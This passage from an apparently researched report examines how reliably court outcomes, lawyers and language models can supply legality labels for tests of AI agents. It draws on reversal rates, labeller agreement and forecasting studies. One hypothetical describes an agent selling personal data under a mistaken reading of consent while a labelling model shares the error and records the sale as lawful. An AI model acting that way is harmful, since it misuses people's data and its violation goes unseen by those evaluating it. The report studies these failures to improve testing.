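The 7.9% figure depends on how appeals are counted and classified. The total includes dismissed appeals and prisoners' requests for permission to appeal, and U.S. Courts records a decision as affirmed if the judges upheld one part and reversed another. If we count only appeals that ended in an affirmance, a reversal or a remand (an order sending the case back for more work), and treat remands as reversals, the figure is 11.8%.

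Some reversals also have nothing to do with mistakes. According to U.S. Courts figures, the D.C. Circuit reversed the trial court in 86.9% of criminal appeals in the year to September 2025, compared with 10.0% two years earlier. The most likely reason is that in January 2025 President Trump pardoned people convicted over the 2021 attack on the Capitol, while many of their appeals were pending. A pardon ends a case without any finding that the trial judge misapplied the law. Without the D.C. Circuit, the national reversal rate for criminal appeals would have been 5.4% instead of 7.5%.

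### Who chooses the cases

The courts of appeals must rule on nearly every appeal that a losing party files, but the Supreme Court chooses its cases. In the 2024 Term it considered 4,021 petitions and agreed to hear 68, or 1.7%. The justices have little reason to spend months on a decision they expect to affirm. They also look for questions on which appeal courts have given opposite answers, so any answer they choose rejects at least one court's. The Texas Supreme Court also mostly hears cases it has chosen, and its reversal rate is almost the same. It reversed 75.8% of the 64 cases argued in its 2025–26 term, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Statistics*.

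Selection on this scale makes the reversal rates for individual lower courts nearly useless. SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025) gives the Ninth Circuit a reversal rate of 100%, but that figure is based on only four cases, and the Ninth Circuit decides more than 5,000 a year.

Parties make their own selection much earlier, when they decide whether to settle. George Priest and Benjamin Klein modelled that choice in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Suppose a plaintiff sues for $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000. If she thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, a trial is worth $70,000 − $15,000 = $55,000 to her, so she will accept any offer above that. If the defendant puts her chance at 50%, he expects a trial to cost him $50,000 + $15,000 = $65,000, and they can settle somewhere in between. But if he puts her chance at 30%, he will pay no more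 than $45,000, and they go to trial. In general, the parties litigate only if

(P − D) × J > C

where P and D are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of her chance of winning, J is the sum at stake and C is their combined costs. In this example, their estimates must differ by more than 30 percentage points.

Competent lawyers seldom disagree enough about a clear case to take it to trial, so most disputes that reach trial are close. In the simplest version of the model, plaintiffs win about half of these trials whatever the legal standard is. If a legislature made it easier to sue, the parties would settle the cases that had become clear and go to trial over the new close ones. So an even split between winners and losers at trial is not evidence that the law is evenly balanced.

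The prediction of one half assumes that both sides have equal stakes and equally good information. Appeals don't fit this prediction, since only 7.9% end in reversal. A convicted defendant may have years of freedom to gain, a publicly funded lawyer and no settlement offer, and so will often appeal with a weak case. A company that expects to face the same legal question in a hundred later lawsuits may settle the cases it might lose and appeal only those it expects to win. Selection can therefore raise or lower a reversal rate, and court statistics rarely show which it has done.

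One alternative is to treat the appeal itself as a sign of error, whatever the appeal court decides. Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, argue that a party who pays for an appeal at least believes the judge made a mistake that a higher court might correct. In 714 American antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006, they found that parties appealed about 10% more often when the case involved complex economic evidence. Parties appealed less often when the judge had taken a basic course in economics, but only in the simpler cases. Baye and Wright controlled for the type of claim and plaintiff, but parties also appeal because a lot of money is at stake, and disputes in which both sides hire economists probably involve more money.

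### What "affirmed" means

American appeal courts apply different standards to different kinds of ruling. They decide points of law afresh (*de novo*), without deferring to the trial judge. They leave a finding of fact in place unless it is clearly wrong, and they overturn a discretionary decision, such as whether to grant a temporary order, only if the judge abused that discretion. They may also affirm a decision that contains a mistake if the mistake didn't affect the result or the losing side failed to object in time.

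Suppose a trial judge finds that a shopper had seen a website's terms and rules that the terms bind him, and an appeal court affirms. The appeal court has decided for itself that a person who has seen such terms is bound by them. It has held only that the judge was not clearly wrong to find that this shopper had seen them. A designer who writes "the user had read the terms" into an item can rely on the first holding and doesn't need the second. She needs to read the opinion to tell them apart, because "affirmed" covers both.

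Patent law provides an example of appellate review without deference to trial judges. A patent's numbered claims define what the inventor owns, and infringement disputes often depend on what the words in those claims mean. From 1998 to 2015 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, decided those meanings afresh, including any underlying factual questions. (The Supreme Court then told it to defer to trial judges on the facts.) In a study published in 2001, Kimberly Moore, later a judge on the Federal Circuit, found that the court ruled that trial judges had misread the claims in about a third of the cases appealed.

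That literature, as Baye and Wright describe it, suggests that trial judges performed poorly. It may also mean that patent claims are hard to read. If an appeal court owes no deference, its reversal rate is simply the rate at which two readers of the same text disagree, and the rank of the second reader doesn't prove that she is right. Suppose that every claim has one correct meaning and that trial judges and appeal panels misread it equally often, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

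d = 2e(1 − e)

If the trial and appeal courts disagree one third of the time, and they err independently and at the same rate, each is wrong 21% of the time. If the appeal court never errs, the trial judges are wrong 33% of the time. If the disputed claims have no single correct meaning, neither court has made an error.

Patent appeals still fail less often than other appeals. In 2025 the Federal Circuit affirmed 70% of the decisions in its intellectual property cases, vacated and sent back 16%, and reversed 9%, according to Sterne Kessler's *2025 Federal Circuit IP Appeals Data and Trends*. Those figures cover every issue in the cases, and patent owners with a great deal at stake bring many of them, so deference is only one of the differences between these cases and appeals elsewhere, where the figure is 7.9%.

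### Busy courts reverse less

Judges have long suspected that an overloaded appeal court lets more decisions stand. Long-run statistics can't settle this, because the kinds of appeal changed as caseloads grew. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) offers a better test, using a surge in immigration appeals. In 2002 the US Attorney General set out to clear a backlog of some 56,000 cases at the government's immigration appeals board. The board began deciding cases faster, and many more people who had lost there appealed to the federal courts. Most of them had to file in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, or the Ninth, on the west coast. Caseloads in both courts jumped by more than 40%.

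Huang looked at ordinary civil appeals rather than immigration cases, because they come from different courts and had no connection with the surge. Between 1999 and 2001, the Second Circuit reversed about 10% of these civil appeals and the Ninth about 13%, counting remands and partial reversals. He estimated that three years into the surge, the extra work had lowered both rates by about four percentage points. Rates in the other circuits stayed roughly level.

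An earlier episode supports his explanation. Between 1996 and 1998, five of the Second Circuit's 13 seats fell vacant, and its reversals dropped. Reversals recovered after the Senate filled four of the seats. The departures and the new appointments both increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents, so a political shift would not explain why reversals fell and then rose.

Huang cautions that some of the missing reversals could have been mistakes, so we can't assume that each one left an error uncorrected. Appeal judges are more likely than trial judges to be right mainly because they have more time, so a hurried appeal court that overrules a trial judge may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Huang's data also don't show whether the change came from judges, their clerks or the courts' procedures.

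A decision's chance of surviving an appeal depended on how many unrelated cases were waiting, even though the courts kept stating the same standards of review.

### From a reversal rate to an error rate

Selection affects how many of the appealed decisions are wrong, while deference and workload affect how many of the wrong ones a court catches. Suppose that every appealed decision is either right or wrong, and that a share e of them are wrong. Let s be the share of wrong decisions that the reviewers overturn, and t the share of right decisions that they uphold. (The letters r and s had other meanings in the discussion of indeterminacy.) The reversal rate r then includes errors caught and correct decisions overturned by mistake:

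r = e × s + (1 − e) × (1 − t)

Solving for e gives the error rate among appealed cases:

e = (r − (1 − t)) / (s + t − 1)

Suppose an appeals court reverses 9% of the decisions it reviews, and that it reverses 60% of wrong decisions and upholds 97% of right ones. The share of appealed decisions that were wrong is then (0.09 − 0.03) / 0.57, or about 11%. In 1,000 appeals, about 105 decisions would be wrong, and the court would reverse 63 of them. It would also reverse 27 of the 895 correct decisions, for a total of 90 reversals.

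If reviewers defer heavily, reversing only 30% of wrong decisions but upholding 99% of correct ones, the error rate is (0.09 − 0.01) / 0.29, or about 28%. In that case, 276 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, and the court reversed 83 of them along with 7 correct ones, again making 90 reversals. The table gives the results for other combinations.

| Wrong decisions caught | Error rate if 97% of right decisions survive | Error rate if 99% of right decisions survive |
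|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | 9% |
| 60% | 11% | 14% |
| 30% | 22% | 28% |

The reversal rate equals the error rate in only one of these six combinations, and that match is a coincidence. A designer who kept only the affirmed decisions would still have some wrong ones. Of the 910 affirmed decisions, 42 (about 5%) were wrong in the first example and 193 (21%) in the second.

The formula also shows how Huang's results could arise without any change in the trial courts. If 20% of the Ninth Circuit's civil appeals came from wrong decisions and the court upheld 99% of the right ones, a reversal rate of 13% would mean that the court caught 61% of the errors, and a rate of 9% would mean that it caught 41%.

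Nobody knows the values of s and t. Giving the same appeals to a second panel would measure how consistent the reviewers are, but measuring how often they are right would require correct answers from a source outside the courts. The formula also fails where the law leaves a question open, because a reversal there replaces one permissible answer with another. Fischman's bounds on error allow for open questions and don't require values for s and t, but they give only a range. A court may also overturn a decision because the law has since changed, so the original label may have been correct under the law at the time.

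### Judges who disagree but do not dissent

A case was probably contested if an appeal judge dissented, but it may have been contested even if nobody did. Writing a dissent takes time, annoys colleagues the judge will sit with for years, and doesn't change the result. Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner call the resulting reluctance "dissent aversion" in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011). They found that dissents in the federal courts of appeals were rarer where caseloads were heavier and in smaller circuits, where the same judges meet more often.

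If judges always recorded their disagreements, the rate of dissent would depend on how often any two of them disagree. When a panel of three splits two to one, two of its three pairs of judges disagree, so if any two judges would disagree about a case 10% of the time, 15% of panels should split. A 10% rate is possible in a court that reverses 8% of decisions, where two judges can disagree at most 16% of the time. In practice, judges dissent in only a few per cent of federal appeals. Some of the difference may be real agreement, either because most appeals are weak or because discussion changes a judge's mind. The rest is disagreement that judges don't record, and the votes don't show how much of it there is.

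The Supreme Court's dissent rate is very different. In the 2024 Term, at least one justice dissented in 33 of the 58 cases with full opinions, or 57%. But one dissenter among nine is enough for a case to count. *The Statistics* records 92 dissenting votes, which imply that two randomly chosen justices disagreed about the result in roughly a quarter of cases. The justices also picked these cases from thousands, often because lower courts had already disagreed about them, so their rate of disagreement, like the 75% reversal rate, can't be applied to ordinary legal questions.

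Justices can also disagree about the reasons for a decision when none of them dissents. In six of the 25 cases without a dissent, one or more justices accepted the result but not all of the majority's reasoning. This doesn't matter if a test designer keeps the facts of the case and copies the result as the label. But if she changes the facts slightly to make a new item, the label depends on the reasoning, which the justices disagreed about.

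### Cases that no higher court decided

Parties settle most lawsuits, and losing parties accept most judgments, so no higher court rules on those cases. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, argue that it is often impossible to know how a higher court would have ruled, and that researchers who train software to predict court decisions wrongly treat the recorded outcome as the truth. They take the term "label indeterminacy" from Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, who studied patients in hospital after a cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. Label indeterminacy differs from legal indeterminacy, because the law might have required one particular result in a settled case even though no court announced it.

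Steging and Zbiegień tested how much this matters with fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges decides most cases there, and a Grand Chamber of 17 judges hears a few, either after a Chamber's judgment or instead of a Chamber. The data contained 5,902 Chamber judgments and 191 Grand Chamber judgments. In judgments before 2015, Chambers found a violation 87% of the time and the Grand Chamber 63%. The difference suggests that cases reaching the Grand Chamber are less one-sided. These figures are not reversal rates, because they mostly concern different cases.

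The researchers treated the Grand Chamber's view as the correct label, so they had no correct label for cases that only a Chamber had decided. They filled in the missing labels in nine ways. In one, they assumed the Chamber had been right. Another used only the Grand Chamber cases, a third copied the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case, and others used the votes of the individual Chamber judges. They then trained the same kind of language model on each version. For one ordinary case, the average prediction ranged from 0.02 (almost certainly no violation) to 0.93 (almost certainly a violation), depending only on which method they had used.

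That range should not be taken as typical, because it comes from one of two examples meant as illustrations, and all of the models predicted poorly. Some did no better than chance on the 34 Grand Chamber cases in the test, so part of the variation may be noise from training. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the effect, because each way of filling the gaps rests on an assumption that nobody can check. The usual assumption is that a judgment was correct because no higher court changed it.

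For a test of AI agents, court records are misleading in two opposite directions. One is that litigated cases make the law on everyday conduct look more doubtful than it is. An agent that books trains, pays invoices and answers customers will do thousands of things that nobody would sue over, so courts never rule on them. If a designer takes all of her test items from reported appeals, her lawyers may disagree about many of them, but she will learn little about how often lawyers would disagree about the agent's ordinary work.

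Some wrong decisions look settled because nobody appealed them. A shopkeeper who wrongly loses $3,000 will not spend $20,000 on an appeal. Suppose the losing parties appeal 1,000 of 10,000 decisions, and 11% of the appealed decisions are wrong but only 3% of the others. There are then 110 errors among the appealed decisions and 270 among the rest, so most of the wrong decisions were never appealed.

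In American criminal cases, a defendant can appeal against a conviction, but prosecutors cannot appeal against an acquittal. If a designer labels conduct "unlawful" when a jury convicted and "lawful" when it acquitted, appeals can expose and correct errors only in the "unlawful" labels. The "lawful" labels are doubtful even when the jury made no mistake, because a failure to prove guilt doesn't show that the conduct was lawful.

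## How reliably lawyers label cases and judge their own certainty

A test designer who can't take labels from court records can ask lawyers for them. Researchers have built many legal datasets this way, mostly to train software that finds clauses in contracts or sorts statutory provisions. Some of these researchers measured how often their labellers agreed.

*I beg to differ* (Braun, 2023) reviewed how the creators of labelled legal datasets handle disagreement over labels. All of them published only one final label per item and left out any labels that conflicted with it. Many also wrote little about how they chose the final label, which makes it hard to judge how reliable their labels are.

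*Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy, 2024) reports that Braun examined 29 publications and found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76. If half of the items in a test are unlawful, a kappa of 0.76 means that two labellers disagree on about 12% of them. If 80% are unlawful, they disagree on about 8%. Some teams used Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can be used with more than two labellers, and their values averaged 0.677, with a maximum of 0.78. By the usual rule of thumb, an alpha of 0.80 is reliable and one of 0.67 supports only tentative conclusions, so the average for these datasets barely met the lower standard and none met the higher one.

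The averages probably overstate how reliable the labelling is, because they leave out every team that published no figure. Teams often said only that a legal expert had done the labelling. Van Dijck and colleagues list several examples. A single expert classified 601 sentences of German tenancy law, and "an analyst" labelled part of an Australian telecommunications code. For a set of 100 service contracts, one law student labelled each section and a paralegal corrected the results. Software trained on such labels may learn to imitate one person's reading, and nobody can tell from the data whether a second lawyer would have agreed with it.

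### Agreement with others and with oneself

Van Dijck and colleagues paid eight third-year law students to mark up 200 provisions, each from a different EU regulation. Groups of two or three students looked for features such as references to other laws or sentences that impose an obligation. The students trained for three months, and the researchers kept rewriting the instructions until they thought misread instructions no longer caused any disagreement.

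The students then worked alone. Afterwards they learned where they had disagreed, but not what the others had marked, and could change their answers. One of the researchers then acted as arbiter and corrected what he considered mistakes. Each student also marked 20 of the provisions a second time, apparently without remembering them. The table gives kappa for references and for the agreement between each student's first and second marks, and alpha for everything else.

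| What the students marked | First attempt | After a second look | After the arbiter | Each student with himself or herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References to other laws | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.77, 0.91 |
| If-then statements | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.39, 0.51, −0.08 |
| Obligations | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.39, 0.54, 0.56 |
| Rights | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.62, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Prohibitions | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 | No examples |
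| Powers | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 | Too few examples |

Prohibitions matter most for a test of lawfulness. On the first attempt, the three students found 14, nine and eight prohibitions in the 200 provisions. They agreed on 95% of all passages, but only because most passages obviously contained no prohibition. After the second look, the counts were 15, 13 and 12, so much of the disagreement probably came from students overlooking prohibitions.

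Disagreement about powers was harder to resolve. For example, the students could not agree on whether a rule that member states "shall establish a legal and administrative framework" gives those states a duty or a power. Other disputes arose because the students saw each provision without the rest of its regulation, so they could not check whether it was an exception to a general rule.

The arbiter's corrections brought agreement close to perfect in most categories, which made the researchers suspicious. He was supposed to correct errors and leave real disagreements alone, but they concluded he had probably imposed his own reading of the guidelines. A high agreement figure calculated after such a step partly reflects the arbiter's influence.

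The students also often disagreed with their own earlier answers. Van Dijck and colleagues think carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because the same students agreed fairly well with one another. They infer that the students considered several readings justified and chose different ones on different days. This can't be the whole explanation, because a student who chose afresh each time among acceptable readings should agree with her own earlier answers about as often as with a colleague's. One student's kappa for if-then statements was 0.71 and 0.79 with the other two students, but −0.08 with that student's own earlier answers. Twenty provisions are a small sample, and the second round came at the end of a long project, so chance and fatigue may both have contributed.

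Rights had the opposite pattern. The students were fairly consistent with themselves but disagreed with one another, which suggests that each had a settled but different idea of what a right is. This is weak evidence because the repeated provisions included only a few examples of rights. In principle, though, having labellers repeat some items lets a designer distinguish those who hold different views of the law from those who are undecided or inattentive, which measuring agreement between labellers cannot do.

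### The same facts, different reasons

Two lawyers can also choose the same label for different reasons. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) gave two human rights law specialists the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The specialists knew which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant had relied on. For each article, they predicted whether the court had found a violation and highlighted the words that supported their prediction. This produced 76 pairs of highlighted texts.

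The average kappa between the two specialists was 0.24, and the highest for any pair was 0.56. The average case was 2,764 words long, of which one specialist highlighted 485 and the other 373. At those lengths, a kappa of 0.24 means that both highlighted roughly 150 of the same words, compared with about 65 if each had chosen at random. This measure is demanding because two lawyers who rely on the same event may highlight different sentences about it. It also measures agreement about reasons, not about whether the state broke the law.

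Much of the disagreement seems to have come from how the researchers posed the question. The court's database often leaves out an applicant's secondary complaints, which Xu and colleagues restored by hand. Average kappa for these complaints was 0.09, compared with 0.28 for the rest. It was also low, at 0.15, for Article 6, the right to a fair trial, which has many parts. The specialists said they had needed to know which part the applicant was relying on. Labellers have the same problem with an item that asks only whether an agent "breached data protection law".

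The specialists agreed more closely on cases that had divided the judges (0.34) than on those the judges had decided unanimously (0.22). Xu and colleagues suggest that the law had become settled by the time the specialists read the cases, but the court's files dated from 2019 to 2022, which left little time for that. Another possibility is that the judges' disagreements depended on a few prominent facts that any specialist would notice.

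They also report, with some surprise, that the specialists highlighted more similar passages when predicting different outcomes. This result is doubtful because their description of how they coded the predictions implies the reverse.

### Lawyers forecasting their own cases

If labellers give a probability with each answer, the designer needs to know whether those probabilities are well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Checking this requires known outcomes, so most of the evidence comes from lawyers predicting what courts or opponents will do.

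Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to each name the minimum result that would count as a win in a case they expected to take to trial, and to estimate their chance of achieving it. When the cases had ended, lawyers who had put their chances at 86% or higher had reached their goals only 70% of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Years of experience made no measurable difference to accuracy. Asking some of the lawyers to list reasons why they might fail did not help either, as Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) reports.

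These lawyers were predicting the success of their own work, measured against goals they had chosen. They also had clients, and taking a side distorts judgement quickly. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2019) reports a classroom experiment in which law students were randomly assigned to represent one side of a legal argument. Within 40 minutes, their predictions favoured that side. The bias did not shrink when they were reminded that prediction requires more neutrality than advocacy.

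Labellers have no client, so they should be less overconfident than the 481 lawyers, though nobody knows by how much. But the designer of a labelling task can accidentally put them on one side. A lawyer hired to "find the violations" in an agent's records has something like a prosecutor's job, and Spamann's result suggests that telling her to be neutral would not remove the resulting bias.

### Forecasting the Supreme Court

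*The supreme court forecasting project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) collected predictions from a statistical model and from legal specialists before the Supreme Court heard each case in its 2002 Term. The 83 specialists, mostly law professors, predicted only cases in their own fields. The model used six facts about each case, including which appeal court it came from, its subject and the kind of party that brought it, but not the text of any statute or precedent.

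The model predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, and the specialists 59%. A majority vote of the specialists on each case would have been right 66% of the time. The specialists did slightly better than the model on the votes of individual justices. Martin, Quinn and Ruger, in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decisionmaking*, explain that the model was better at predicting the five most conservative justices. One of them was Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case.

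A newer model is closer to an experienced court-watcher. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained Llama 3.1, a freely downloadable language model from Meta, on Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms, then tested it on the 2024 term. The training data included information from the lower court's decision, the parties' briefs and the justices' questions at oral argument. The table compares the model's accuracy with that of other forecasters.

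| Forecaster | Term | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal specialists, individually | 2002 | 68% | 59% |
| Ruger and colleagues' model | 2002 | 67% | 75% |
| Always predicting reversal | 2024 | 65% | 73% |
| Online forecasting crowd | 2024 | 81% | 76% |
| Stiglitz's model | 2024 | 74% | 82% |

The 82% accuracy of Stiglitz's model is less impressive than it looks, because always predicting a reversal would have been right in 73% of the cases. The test contained fewer than 60 cases, so the model got about five more right than that rule and about three more than the crowd. The crowd predicted votes better than the model, but its members could read commentary on the cases and change their predictions until shortly before the decision.

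Stiglitz's model is also fairly well calibrated. Its probabilities for individual votes differed from the actual frequencies by about six percentage points on average. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, was 0.17 (lower is better). Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for someone who is always certain of a reversal. A fairer comparison is with someone who gives every vote a 65% chance of being for reversal, who would score about 0.23.

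Predicting how a court will rule is a different skill from stating the law. Stiglitz found that oral argument greatly improved the predictions for some justices, including Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor. A justice's hostile questions are good evidence of how she will vote, but they don't change whether the conduct in the case was lawful. Predictions were most accurate, at about 90%, for cases decided in June, which include many of the most controversial. Stiglitz thinks the justices divided along familiar lines in these cases. Outcomes can therefore be predictable even on questions that sharply divide lawyers.

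The specialists' 59% is likewise a poor measure of how well they know the law, because a professor can describe the existing precedents correctly and still not foresee that five justices will change them. Only someone who agrees with Holmes that law is a prediction of what courts will do would have to rank a six-variable model above the professors in knowledge of the law. A good forecasting record is a reason to hire someone to write labels that predict rulings, but it is much weaker evidence that their labels will correctly state what the law requires.

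The same distinction affects whether students can replace judges as labellers. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave 91 students from elite American law schools the war-crimes appeal they had earlier given federal judges. The students' decisions, unlike the judges', varied with precedent and not with how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Students might therefore predict judges' rulings poorly, but their answers could be the better evidence of what the precedents require.

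### When a case feels hard

Designers may ask labellers to mark the hard items, expecting to find the questions on which lawyers are evenly divided. In *Judicial Perceptions of Legal Difficulty*, Sheppard, Coenen and Moshirnia (2026) tested whether the feeling that a question is difficult reliably indicates such a division. The answer matters to courts because American judges must often decide whether a rule was "clearly established" or a text unambiguous.

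Two studies, one with laypeople and one with judges, compared how difficult participants found each case with how the votes divided. In both groups, as the vote became more lopsided, the majority found the case easier on average and the minority found it harder. People who find a case unusually hard may therefore be facing an evenly balanced question, or may have reached an answer that nearly everyone else would reject.

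This is less strange than it sounds. It follows from the kind of model that Norris used for Canadian judges, in which each judge sees the strength of a claim with some error. Suppose that labellers' impressions of how strongly the law points to "unlawful" are spread around an average m in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A labeller answers "unlawful" if her impression is above zero, and the item feels hard if her impression is close to zero. When m is zero or more, the average distance from zero is

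majority: m + φ(m) / Φ(m)

minority: φ(m) / Φ(−m) − m

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. A larger distance means the item feels easier.

| How the labellers divide | Average distance, majority | Average distance, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 70% to 30% | 1.02 | 0.63 |
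| 90% to 10% | 1.48 | 0.47 |

In the last row, most labellers' impressions are well above zero. Most of the few who answer "lawful" are just below zero because they read the facts or the law in an unusual way, so they find the item harder than labellers find an evenly divided one. This can happen even if they don't know what their colleagues think.

The same model gives a rough estimate of how well a "hard" rating identifies items that divide lawyers. Suppose a test has 80 items on which lawyers split 90 to 10, and 20 on which they split evenly. A labeller who marks an item as hard whenever her impression is within 0.5 of zero will mark about 22 items. About eight of these will be evenly split items. The other 14 will be items on which lawyers split 90 to 10, and she will be in the minority on about five of them.

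In this example, a "hard" rating raises the chance that the labeller is in a small minority from 8% to about 23%, and the chance that the item is evenly divided from 20% to about 35%, but neither becomes likely. A designer who removed every item this labeller found hard would remove mostly uncontested items and keep more than half of the evenly divided ones.

This pattern holds only on average, and some lone dissenters are confident. A specialist who knows of a recent decision that the other labellers missed may find the item easy and be the only one to get it right. So although low confidence in a minority answer is a reason to suspect a mistake, a confident dissenter's explanation is worth reading.

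Richard Re's article *Clarity Doctrines* distinguishes an interpreter's confidence in her own reading from her confidence about what other interpreters would think. He argues that different legal rules need different kinds of clarity. For example, if the rule of lenity exists to give people fair notice of what is criminal, courts applying it should ask how others would read the statute. A designer looking for contested items needs labellers' confidence about what others would think, but a difficulty rating mostly reflects a labeller's confidence in her own reading.

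### Language models as labellers

Language models cost far less than lawyers and can label thousands of items, as GPT-5.2 did for the terms of service in ScrapeBench. In that case, the researchers had already settled most of the legal questions in their detailed instructions. Models are less reliable when they have to make the legal judgements themselves.

A model's answer may depend on how the designer words the question. In *Off-The-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (*Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2026, issue 4), Jonathan Choi tested models as interpreters of legal language. He found that their judgements changed considerably with the phrasing of the prompt, the choice of model and the method of turning its output into an answer. When he compared the models with a survey, they also matched ordinary people's understanding of words poorly. These findings cast doubt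 on even the narrowest labels, which claim only that the words of a rule cover an action.

Some models change their answers even when the wording stays the same. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme wrote 500 questions based on real disputes, each with facts and arguments for both sides. They repeatedly asked leading models of the time which party should win, using settings that minimised randomness, and the models sometimes picked different winners for the same question. The questions were hard, and the models, such as GPT-4o, are now well out of date. Newer ones may be more consistent, and a designer can easily check by asking each question twenty times in several wordings.

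A model that always gives the same answer may still differ from legal experts, and how much it differs depends on which experts it is compared with. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that judges and students had also been given. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, as the students had but the judges had not. Posner and Saran tried prompting it to decide more like the judges, but this failed. A designer who wants to forecast rulings should count this as a failure, but one who wants labels based on the legal authorities might prefer the model to the judges. The study used only one case, so it provides little evidence about other fields of law.

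Models may also reach the right result for reasons a lawyer would not accept. Xu and colleagues compared the words that several small language models relied on with those their specialists had highlighted, and found little agreement (kappa of about 0.1). Giving the models the text of the relevant article improved their predictions of the court's decisions but left kappa almost unchanged. Those models were far weaker than current ones, but the result is a reason not to judge a labeller only by how often it matches court outcomes. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024), a later study of the same court, found that models' confidence corresponded only loosely to how the judges had divided. A model's probability of 60% therefore does not reliably indicate that 60% of judges would agree.

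Designers could try to solve these problems by asking several models and trusting the answers on which they agree, but this works less well when the models make the same mistakes. Three models that were each wrong on about 10% of items would all be wrong on about one item in a thousand if their mistakes were unrelated, and on about 100 in a thousand if their mistakes were identical.

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), compared more than 350 models on general tests, not legal ones. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure can't be applied directly to legality labels, because these usually have only two options, and two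 models that are both wrong then always give the same answer. To measure shared errors on legal items, a designer would have to compare the models with lawyers who labelled the same items independently.

Shared errors are especially harmful in tests of AI agents, because the agent is itself a language model. Suppose an agent and the model that labels its actions both wrongly treat consent to one use of personal data as covering every other use. If the agent sells the data, the labelling model marks the sale as lawful, which lowers the recorded violation rate.

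## Writing the question and the scale of answers

Some of the disagreement in the study by Xu and colleagues came from questions that were too vague. A test designer can prevent this by writing more precise questions. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to be about the law.

### What an item has to fix

*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) argues that a legal task is easier to evaluate when it has an identifiable correct answer and when the relevant information is observable. A designer often can't supply the correct answer, but she can give every labeller the same information.

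"The United States" is rarely specific enough as a jurisdiction, because federal appeal courts differ and states have their own laws. The item should name the court whose precedents apply and give a date. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) points out that a decision closely matching a question may be irrelevant because a later one overruled it. Labellers should ignore anything decided after the item's date.

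Labellers should also treat the stated facts as proved and assume that somebody sues, so that the odds of a lawsuit don't affect the label. An American tax regulation, the eCFR's *Substantial understatement of income tax*, similarly requires anyone judging the strength of a tax position to ignore the chance that the government will never audit the return.

The item must also state whose conduct the labeller is judging, since laws bind persons and not AI agents. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, says that telling AIs to follow the law as it now stands is like telling cows or rocks to follow it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) suggests a way around this by considering conduct that would be a civil or criminal wrong if a human did it. An item can therefore ask whether a human employee with the same instructions and information would have broken the law by taking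 the same action.

This substitution needs care where the law depends on who is acting. If the agent drafts a will for a customer, the item must specify whether the imagined employee is a licensed lawyer. Scale can matter too. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI systems. If an agent sends 50,000 messages in an hour, the imagined employee should also send 50,000 in an hour.

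### Rules that depend on intent

*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) adopts a classification by the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, who sorted offences by the state of mind they require. Some require knowledge, while others require only negligence, meaning that a reasonable person would have known. Strict liability offences, such as speeding, require no particular state of mind, so an item about one need not describe the agent's state of mind.

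For offences that require knowledge or intent, the simplest approach is to state the mental element as a fact, such as "The agent knew that the delivery date was false." Labellers then only have to apply the law. This works for written items, but a designer who scores what an agent actually did has to infer what it knew and intended. *Law-Following AI* suggests, for example, that an agent could count as knowing whatever was in its input, and that its instructions and written reasoning could be evidence of its intent.

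Another option in *Law-Following AI* is to judge only the act and its foreseeable results. An agent would commit the offence if it did the prohibited act and a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. O'Keefe et al. suggest marking such an offence with an asterisk, as in "deceptive business practice*", to distinguish it from the real crime. Test designers could copy this notation, because a violation rate that ignores intent does not measure how often an agent commits crimes.

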